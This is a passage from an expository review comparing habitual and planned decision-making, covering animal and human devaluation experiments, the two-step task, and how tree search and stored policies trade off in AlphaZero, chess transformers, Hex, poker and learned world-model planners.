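Long training doesn't always produce habits, though. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, reviewed experiments in which rats learned two actions for two different foods and stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The rats' last action before eating, putting their heads into the food tray, also seemed to stay sensitive, although the evidence for this was weaker. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports a similar split in mice.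 After long training, devaluation no longer affected their lever pressing, but it still affected their licking and their checks of the place where the reward arrived.

Experimenters have had much more trouble producing the effect in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training then pressed the key for that snack less, while those with three days did not. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reported five failures to find an effect of extra training, including in close copies of the 2009 experiment, and two later replications by other groups also failed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found no effect either, and suggested that people might need weeks or months of repetition.

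Some of these experimenters noticed that many of their volunteers ignored devaluation after just one day, and concluded that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some volunteers still wanted the snacks, since someone who feels full may want them for later. They used money instead, and devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it from a gain into a loss. Of their 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Most students in both groups adjusted, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the new payoffs. In the data from two of the earlier studies, people also looked more habitual when devaluation had worked less well on them. A failure to adjust is therefore poor evidence of a stored response unless the experimenter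 has checked that that individual no longer wants the outcome.

Passing the test is ambiguous too, since a successor representation adjusts to devaluation without any planning.

### The two-step task

Outcome devaluation can be used only once per animal, so it gives one measurement each. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats a small version of the test on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time, and symbol B reverses these percentages. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

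The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a person picks A, lands on yellow and wins. A learner that repeats rewarded actions becomes more likely to pick A again. A planner becomes more likely to pick B, since B usually leads to yellow. If the win raises the expected payoff on yellow from 0.5 to 0.6 while blue stays at 0.5, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.57.

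Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The estimated effect of reward was positive in 14 people, and the estimates for 10 people fit the planner's pattern. Seven people showed both. When the experimenters fitted a weighted mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for the stored values and 39% for planning.

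Many researchers have since used the task to measure how much people plan, but an agent can produce the planner's pattern of choices without planning. The links between symbols and screens stay fixed while the payoffs change, so an agent could store the 70% and 30% probabilities as a successor representation, multiply them by the current payoffs and choose exactly as the planner does.

A still simpler agent may also pass. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that under some conditions learners without a world model can look like planners. For example, an agent can learn the rule "when the rewards have been coming from yellow, pick B". It then switches to B after a win on yellow, as a planner would, but without forecasting anything. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that the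 kinds of small design changes experimenters often make can also produce the planner's pattern in agents that only repeat rewarded choices.

The 61% is also open to question. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers people who store a pair of actions as a routine, such as "left, then right", and plan only to choose among routines. After a win they may repeat both presses even when the second screen is different, which looks like habit in the usual analysis. In two experiments designed to separate the explanations, people used such routines and stored action values at the same time. Planning also earned people almost nothing extra in the original task, a problem that later designers fixed, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022). The 39% may reflect how much planning was worth in this game more than how much planning people are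 able to do.

### Changing the reward or changing the route

A change of route distinguishes the successor representation from planning. One experiment tried this on 58 people, who played twenty short games. In each game, they learned two three-step sequences of images that led to different rewards. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with one change. In some games the two final rewards were swapped, and in others each middle image now led to the other sequence's ending. Either change reversed which starting image was better. The players then said which starting image they preferred, having seen neither since the change.

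A planner should adjust equally well to a change of reward and a change of route, while an agent using a table of action values should adjust to neither. The players shifted their preferences after both changes, but significantly more after the change of reward. They also took longer to answer after the change of route. A mixture of a successor representation and planning would explain both results, if people mostly use stored predictions and do some slow recalculation when those predictions no longer hold.

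But people might also be full planners who learn about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which repeated the tests with 130 low-risk drinkers, includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. The archive problem can separate the two explanations because it changes only a reward. This planner should handle it easily, while a successor representation fails because the robot has never turned that way. When the earlier experimenters ran a second study with a problem of this kind, people again adjusted best to the simple change of reward, which favours stored predictions.

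### How a brain might choose between habit and planning

In rats, the two ways of choosing depend on partly different brain regions. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while rats with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training. Each system can apparently take over when the other is damaged, so an intact brain must have some way of determining which one controls behavior.

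Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each system estimates the chance that an action will lead to reward and tracks the variance of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty.

The planner's estimates are more certain early in training because it uses experience efficiently. Once it learns that the tray contains food, it can immediately raise its estimate for every action that leads to the tray, whereas stored values are updated one action at a time, working back from the food. But one assumption of the model is that each step of search adds some error that more training doesn't remove, while looking up a stored value adds none. With enough training, the stored value of pressing the lever becomes more certain than the planner's estimate, and the simulated rat stops responding to devaluation.

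The same assumptions explain the exceptions. Entering the food tray is only one step from the reward, so the planner's estimates have less error and it continues to control that action. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so its stored values never become certain enough to control its behavior. The model reproduced all these patterns, though the experimenters already knew them when they built it.

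The model doesn't fully explain why brains have habits, because the planner has to finish its calculation before the variances can be compared. Using the habit therefore saves no thinking. In contrast, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) has the agent decide whether to search before it starts. The agent estimates how much its choice could improve if it knew the exact values, and compares this with the reward it would lose by waiting. If it earns 0.05 points a second on average and a search takes two seconds, it searches only if the estimated improvement is more than 0.1 points. After short training, the stored values are uncertain and a search may well reveal a better action. After long training, one action has a clearly higher stored value, so searching seems pointless. If the food is then poisoned, the agent keeps pressing for it, because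 devaluation hasn't changed the stored values it uses to decide whether to search.

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) instead considers a penalty on the complexity of the behaviour itself. An agent under pressure to keep its behaviour easy to describe does well to have a simple default policy for most situations and a more complex one for the exceptions. In a model of the two-step task under this pressure, the simple policy behaves like a habit and the complex one like a planner.

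The division between the systems may be less clean than these models suggest. In brain scans from the original two-step experiment, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both stored values and values computed by planning, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Most researchers had expected that region to show learning from stored values alone. Daw, Niv and Dayan had suggested a mixed method in which the brain searches a few steps ahead and then uses stored values for the rest, as Kearns and colleagues proposed for their sampling planner. The brain could compare uncertainties at each step and stop searching when the stored value is good enough.

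### New goals, thinking time and edited plans

Three other tests are useful when an experimenter can't easily devalue an outcome or block a path.

In Tolman's version of the new-goal test, a rat explores a maze without any reward, then finds food at one spot and has to get there from the start of the maze. A table of action values doesn't help the rat, because it found no reward while exploring. A planner passes, and so does an agent with a successor representation learned by wandering the whole maze. A trained robot may also pass using stored responses if it receives its destination as an input and has practised with many destinations. The test is more informative when the new goal is unlike any in training.

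Extra thinking time should help an agent that computes its answer at the moment of choosing and make no difference to one that looks it up. In "forced-response" experiments, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, people had to respond at a set moment. The same people gave an old, practised response when they had little time and the correct new one when they had longer. This shows that the correct response took time to prepare, but they may have spent that time recalling a new instruction or holding back the old response rather than planning. Experimenters can run the same test on an artificial network by giving it extra computation before it moves.

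With a network, researchers can also intervene on the plan itself. Suppose they find a pattern of activity in the robot that corresponds to "storeroom, then laboratory" and replace it with the pattern for "office, then workshop". If the robot then goes through the office, the pattern guides its movements and isn't just a by-product of them. Damage to a rat's brain can't show this, because it removes a whole region without showing what the region was computing. But a robot that retrieves a finished routine from memory would respond to the edit in the same way as one that has just compared several routes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to leave the chosen route alone and change a prediction, for example so that the robot predicts that the laboratory door will be shut. A planner should then switch to the office, while a robot running a stored routine should carry on to the storeroom.

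## How much training compute a search at decision time replaces

Researchers can measure the trade-off between storing strategies and planning in game-playing programs by switching off only the search. Most of these programs use learned estimates in the search, and many also use the search to train those estimates.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, chooses its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. A neural network with two outputs guides the search. For a position s, the policy output assigns a probability P(s, a) to each legal move a, and the value output estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

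The search builds a tree of positions over many *simulations*. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, N(s) is the number of simulations through the position, N(s, a) is the number that took the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it. It then carries the network's value back up the path, updating the averages and counts and reversing the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often. Older versions have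 no value network, so they play random moves to the end of the game and use the result as the value.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that favours a move because it wins a pawn. Suppose the network gives this move a probability of 0.8 and a quiet move 0.2, and the exploration constant c is 1.5. After 25 simulations, 20 have taken the pawn and five have made the quiet move. If their average values are 0.4 and 0.3, the moves score 0.69 and 0.55, so the next simulation takes the pawn again. But if the 20 simulations have found a dangerous reply and average only 0.1, taking the pawn scores 0.39 and the next simulation tries the quiet move.

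The search uses no chess knowledge beyond the network and the rules. It improves on the policy because it applies the network to later positions, where the dangerous reply is already on the board and easier to judge.

### Training the result back into the policy

Once a search has found a better move, a network can learn to choose that move without searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used this idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* to develop a training method called *expert iteration*. The apprentice, a neural network, plays against itself to produce positions. The expert, a tree search, then examines each position, and the apprentice trains to match the share of simulations that the expert gave to each move. The updated apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, and the cycle repeats.

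They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network on 400,000 moves chosen by an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided search, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original. As the cycle continued, later networks playing without search beat earlier networks playing with it.

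AlphaZero uses the same cycle on a much larger scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained its network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the network's value v with the game's result z, and the second compares its move probabilities p with the search's shares π. They used 5,000 processors to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network on them. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero didn't lose once to Stockfish, then a champion chess program. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, though it spent far more computation on each.

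In this cycle, the same search is both decision-time planning during a training game and background planning for the network. If the search is switched off after training, the program plays from stored responses, nearly all of which came from planning. Most of the training compute in these programs therefore goes to search. Braun's chess program ran an estimated 100 billion simulations during training, about 120 for every example the network trained on.

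### Chess with the search switched off

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search after training on the results of another program's search. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. During a game, the transformer predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance.

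They compared it with other programs in a tournament and gave each an *Elo rating*. A player rated 100 points above its opponent scores about 64% on average, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above scores about 91%. The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, each with and without search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
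|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711. The transformer therefore learned to play very well, but the rating gap implies that it would score only about 9% against that version of Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and memorising positions doesn't explain this result, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in its training data. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6% of the puzzles, but its tournament rating was 171 points higher than the transformer's.

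Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. But Leela's policy network alone came within 178 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can replace much of what 400 simulations add. The middle column still involves a little planning, because a program using only its value network tries each legal move and evaluates the position that follows. A network may also look ahead internally when the search is switched off, a possibility researchers have since investigated in Leela.

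Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs. AlphaZero and Leela receive the game's history and learned by playing themselves, while the transformer receives little more than the current board and learned from Stockfish. The transformer also needed help to finish won games. When several moves seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, which could lead to a draw. To prevent this, when its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm the prediction and choose among those moves.

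Playing without search can also take a lot of computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that the 270-million-parameter transformer uses about 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, because it has to run once for each legal move. One run of AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion, so 400 simulations take at most about 708 billion. The transformer therefore saved less than half the computation per move, and it played worse than AlphaZero did with search. Monroe and Chalmers designed a network better suited to the chessboard that runs only once per move. It matched the transformer on puzzles and reached a rating of 2347, slightly above the transformer's, with a thirtieth of the computation. Its training still relied heavily on search, since it learned from 500 million games in which an older network had searched 600 positions per move.

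### The exchange rate in Hex

Measuring how much training replaces how much search requires networks with many different amounts of training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks during training and played them against each other. Until play was nearly perfect, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points.

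Jones then varied the size of the search tree on the 9×9 board from one position to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed only about a fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well. An agent that needed 225 units per move would need 15 after ten times the training and 1 after a hundred times. The saving stops once the search tree is down to one position.

From this exchange rate it is possible to work out how to divide a budget. Let T be the training compute and D the decision compute per move. Because 15 is about 10^1.18, D falls in proportion to 1/T^1.18 at a fixed playing strength. An agent that makes n moves over its lifetime uses T + n·D in total, and this is lowest when

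T = 1.18 · n · D.

Training should therefore take about 54% of the total compute, however many moves the agent makes. But an agent that will make a hundred times as many moves should get about eight times as much training compute and use about a twelfth as much compute on each move.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve the policy over all positions.

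The rate at which search at decision time replaces training compute comes from one small game with simple rules, and may be different elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones on how much training compute search can replace.

### The same measurement in chess in 2026

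Braun trained a chess network of 6.32 million parameters for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, which cost $43.20 to rent. Playing from the policy network alone, without search, it had a rating of 1,658. The rating rose to 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added nearly 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added 137.

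These ratings come from 100-game matches against an older version of Stockfish, and Braun estimates sampling errors of about 50 points either way. They are on a different scale from the ratings in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, so the two sets are not comparable, but a few hundred simulations produced a large gain in both.

More training could not have replaced the search in this case. Late in training, the network's average rating with 64 simulations per move rose by only 3 points in about nine hours. Jones's exchange rate, by contrast, is based on networks of many sizes, so extra compute could go into a larger network as well as a longer run. Braun suggests that substantial improvement would need a change of method, such as a much larger network or deeper searches during training.

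Search couldn't fully make up for a weak network either. Braun trained a second network, about 13 times smaller, on positions from the first one's games. With 100,000 simulations per move it reached 2,873, about what the first network reached with 1,000. A less accurate policy makes the search explore worse lines, and less accurate value estimates make it misjudge the positions at the end of them.

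### Poker and the bets nobody stored

Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far more than a program can store, because players can bet almost any amount. Programmers used to solve a simplified version in advance, with only a few bet sizes, and store the resulting strategy, called a *blueprint*. If the opponent bet $101 and the blueprint covered only $100, the program treated the bet as $100.

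Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how much a player can lose through this rounding. In a smaller poker game, they gave one player a strategy that didn't cover bets of three-quarters of the pot and let the other player make them. When the first player rounded such bets to a stored size, a perfect opponent could win 1.465 big blinds more per hand than against perfect play. (The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of the hand.) When the first player computed a new strategy after each such bet, this extra amount fell to 0.119 big blinds.

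A poker program can't search from the current position alone, because the best play depends on cards it can't see and on what the opponent could have done earlier. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which only the first player sees a coin. That player can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it is heads and paying 50 cents if it is tails, or let the second player guess. The first player wins a dollar if the guess is wrong and loses a dollar if it is right. The second player's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. If the prices for heads and tails are swapped, it is to guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. The program therefore needs estimates of what the opponent could have won by choosing differently, which it takes from the blueprint.

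The poker program Libratus used a precomputed blueprint strategy for the early betting rounds and computed its strategy during play from the third round on. Doing so earlier would have taken too much computation, because each calculation had to continue to the end of the hand. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced a way to stop the calculation sooner. Where the calculation stops, the program, Modicum, lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, so it can't rely on the opponent playing in one fixed way. Preparing Modicum took 700 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). It played against Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8, recent competition winners that played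 entirely from stored tables. Slumbot's tables had taken about 250,000 core-hours to compute, and Baby Tartanian8's about 2 million.

Using only its blueprint, Modicum lost to Slumbot by 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand and to Baby Tartanian8 by 57. When it also searched during play, it beat Slumbot by 11 and Baby Tartanian8 by 6. These margins are small but statistically significant. In this game, a modest amount of search replaced more than 99% of the computation used to produce the stored strategies.

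### Which side of the trade is cheaper

Modicum takes about 20 seconds per hand on four cores, or at most 80 core-seconds. By the break-even test from the second section, it would therefore have to play about 11 million hands to use as much computation as Slumbot, and about 90 million to match Baby Tartanian8. Modicum would use fewer than 3,400 core-hours, including preparation, over the 120,000 hands of the Libratus match. A stored strategy would use less computation for a website that deals billions of hands, as long as its players kept to bets that the strategy covers.

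A time limit can also rule out search. Braun estimates that 100,000 simulations take under five seconds on one graphics card, which is fine in a slow game of chess but too long for a robot that has to avoid a collision. Running simulations in parallel saves time but makes each one less useful, because it can't use the results of those still running. With 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at once made matches about 11 times faster but reduced playing strength by about 45 points, and with 100 simulations per move the reduction was about 235 points.

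A good policy doesn't always need a search to learn from, which helps where time is short. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play a real-time strategy game by having it play against itself and adjusting it directly from wins and losses. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

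How often situations recur also matters, but in chess this depends on what counts as the same situation. Braun found that the network had already evaluated only about 1% to 4% of the positions the search met, so storing exact positions would have saved very little. Positions recur more often in the opening. In Ruoss and colleagues' data, 14.7% of positions from new games were already in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. Elsewhere, a stored policy is useful only if it generalises to similar positions, as these networks do in ordinary games, though altered starting positions are a harder test.

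An agent can also limit search to decisions where its policy is unsure. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a program for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that searches during combat only if its policy gives the most likely option a probability below 0.9. Search raised the program's success rate by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, a modest gain over an already strong policy. But a policy can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is an imperfect guide to where search would help. In Braun's tests, continuing to search closely contested positions was often worthwhile even after the search had mostly settled on one move, and simple rules for stopping early tended to stop in those positions.

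## When planning carries over to unfamiliar situations better than stored responses

The best action can change while the rules that determine what each action does stay the same. If the delivery robot's laboratory moves to another room, most of the responses stored for the old destination become wrong, but a step east still takes the robot one cell east and a shut door still stops it. A robot that plans from those rules can work out a new route without more training.

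*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a simple example of a stored response failing. It tested two trained policies on simulated robot tasks after the objects had been moved. When the target was far from its usual place, one policy failed every time and often grasped whatever lay near the old position. The other policy failed on every task. Although it could predict future images, it kept closing its gripper where the object used to be.

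### What has to hold in the new situation

Planning carries over only if the agent's model, its list of options and its way of evaluating outcomes all still work. If someone has waxed the floor and each step now slides the robot two cells, its predictions are wrong for every route. If the only way into the laboratory is to ask a person to unlock it, and asking is not among the actions the robot considers, more search won't help. And if the robot judges each position by its straight-line distance from the laboratory, it may walk into a dead end separated from the laboratory by a wall.

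The list can also contain options that don't exist. Some planners use a network to generate target states to plan towards. Zhao found that most of these agents treat every generated target as reachable, including impossible ones, and called this "delusional planning". Adding a second network that learned to reject infeasible targets significantly improved several kinds of planner.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, tested what happens when only the world model fails. They trained world models for four simulated control tasks, then changed the physics in eight ways, for example by altering how the controls move the agent. The goal and the evaluation stayed the same, so the planner had to learn the new physics but not relearn the task. With its old model, the planner averaged 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it kept correcting the model from its own experience over 500 attempts,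 its best average score rose to 0.678. It also beat a stored policy that kept learning over the same number of attempts, even though only the policy received the true reward.

### How search exploits an error

Suppose the robot's best real route to the laboratory takes 14 steps. Its learned model is nearly right, but for each of the other routes there is a 1% chance that the model includes a gap in a wall that isn't there, which makes the route look 10 steps long. If the robot compares the best route with five others, there is a 5% chance that at least one has a false gap. With 100 others the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Whenever a route has a false gap, the robot chooses such a route, because it looks shorter than any real one. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but more search makes a bad choice more likely because the robot picks the route with the lowest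 predicted length, and the lowest predictions are the mistaken ones.

An error in the evaluation has the same effect. If the map is right but the robot greatly overestimates the value of standing in one cupboard, a wider search is more likely to find a way into it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in learned world models released by other researchers. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples plans and narrows them down over repeated rounds. Tian and colleagues ran its current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the outcome the model predicted for the chosen plan kept improving. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one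 on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Keeping the actions within the range seen in training prevented only some of the failures. The errors in the door task came partly from training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Inferring the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones worked better, raising success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

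The cross-entropy method was much more robust in an earlier test. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared it with a planner that improves a single plan by following the model's gradient. The gradient planner found plans that looked good in the model but failed in the simulator, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap. This comparison used a maze task, and Tian and colleagues also found no lost solutions on that task when they used the same method and type of model. The two results are therefore compatible, and how far a search exploits the model's errors seems to depend on the task as well as the planner.

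### New mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner with five methods that train policies. All six learned from recordings of a ball moving at random through mazes, and all could reach every goal when trained and tested on a single maze. When tested on new mazes, the planner did well after training on only five, while the policies failed. The more the new mazes differed from the training mazes, the worse the policies did.

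The planner could also take on a new task without more training. To make it flee from a pursuer instead of approaching a goal, the experimenters reversed the sign of its evaluation, so it searched for plans that ended far from the pursuer. Four of the policy methods can only approach goals, so they couldn't attempt this. The fifth could, but it was worse than the planner at getting away.

In a familiar setting with plenty of good data, the planner did worst of the six methods. It crossed between two rooms in 79.6% of trials, while the policies succeeded in 86% to 100%. When the training data contained no trips through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34.4%, but one policy method still succeeded every time. That method learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction through that representation.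 Directions learned inside each room apparently carried over to trips between rooms, so a stored rule can generalise better than a planner if it captures the right regularity. The planner also took about 100 times longer to run.

Long routes can eliminate the planner's advantage too. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which agents trained on 25 mazes and then had to navigate 20 new ones. On routes of 5 to 8 squares, the planner succeeded in every trial and the best policy in 88%. On routes of 13 to 16 squares, the planner succeeded in 44% and the policy in 48%. Prediction errors accumulate over a long plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with its length. A planner that first chose waypoints and then planned the movements between them succeeded on 83% of the long routes.

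### Chess positions left out of training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer of the same size as the searchless model described in the previous section to predict Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board. They then tested the transformer on these positions and on others that training could not have included, and compared its moves with those of a newer version of Stockfish.

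| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
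| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The transformer nearly always made legal moves, although nothing forced it to. It is harder to tell from the table how often it chose good ones. The puzzles usually have only one good move, so any other move is usually a mistake. On the puzzles, the transformer matched Stockfish almost as often in unfamiliar positions as in ordinary ones.

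Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and many first moves are reasonable. A player can disagree with Stockfish about which is best and still play well, so matching its first choice only 22.7% of the time doesn't mean the transformer's other moves were bad. The 88.8% in the last column, for moves in Stockfish's top ten, is close to what random choice would give. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and neither program ever moved a pawn by a single square, which leaves 12. Choosing among those at random would put a move in the top ten 83% of the time and match the first choice 8% of the time. The transformer's choices were clearly better than random overall, but the table doesn't show how good they were.

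In the positions with only knights and rooks, White has up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king. Many moves probably win there, so the 2% figure may also overstate the failure. But only 13.8% of the transformer's moves were in Stockfish's top ten, and Mészáros and colleagues concluded that it could not adapt its strategy to these positions.

Whole games give a better measure of playing strength. The transformer played 100 games against each of the five weakest of Stockfish's 21 levels. In standard chess it came third of the six players, ahead of levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960 it came fifth, ahead of level 0 only. Stockfish can apply the same search to the new positions, while the transformer loses the benefit of familiar openings.

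Against people and programs on the chess site Lichess, the transformer did about as well in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in standard chess (rated 1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled starting position hurts both sides.

The experimenters also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer won 107 of its 500 games but came last. Ordinary Stockfish couldn't take part because its search relies on an evaluation designed for games that end in checkmate, and White has no king. The experimenters had to use a version built for chess variants.

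### The same network with and without search

Switching off the search in a single agent, as in the board-game tests, isolates the effect of planning better than comparing a planner with a separately trained policy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) did this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of starting with the rules. The paper used eight tasks, including Go, video games and simulated robots, and scored each version of the agent on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full MuZero.

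A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its training targets, had a median score of 46.7%. Searching deeper to compute the targets raised the score to 68.5%, searching to choose actions during training instead raised it to 66.7%, and doing both raised it to 90.3%. Search after training therefore added only the last tenth. Planning helped mostly by improving the stored policy, although Go and one of the robot tasks also depended heavily on search after training.

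These tests used the same tasks as training, where a stored policy should do well. Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to about 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors, helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but they still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

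With a perfect model, the remaining errors had to come from the policy and the value estimates that guided the search. In another test, the agents' scores collapsed when they searched all moves evenly instead of favouring the policy's more likely moves, even with the perfect simulator. The value estimates were probably worst for moves the policy rarely made, and an even search includes many of those. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation. If the policy and value estimates do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

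MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's predictions were worse for actions the agent was less likely to take. Without guidance from the policy, search with the learned model worked to some extent in a pole-balancing task and failed completely in two other games. The policy keeps the search among actions the model predicts well, which prevents many errors but also makes it harder to find a very different strategy when one is needed.

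### Planning before or after the change

An agent with a model could also use background planning to prepare for new situations. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with decision-time planning, starting with simple agents that keep their models in tables. Their decision-time planner simulated taking each action and then following a fixed policy, and chose the action with the best result. Their background planner was a version of Dyna-Q that kept planning until its policy was the best possible according to the model.

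The background planner does at least as well as the decision-time planner if the model ranks their resulting policies in the right order, because the background planner's policy is by construction the best one in the model. If the ranking is wrong, the decision-time planner does at least as well, because it has changed its behaviour less in response to the model. In experiments where both agents started with a misleading model and corrected it from experience, the decision-time planner was ahead at first and the background planner later, and this pattern repeated after the goal moved. But the result depends on how far each agent follows its model, and would not hold for a decision-time planner that searched exhaustively.

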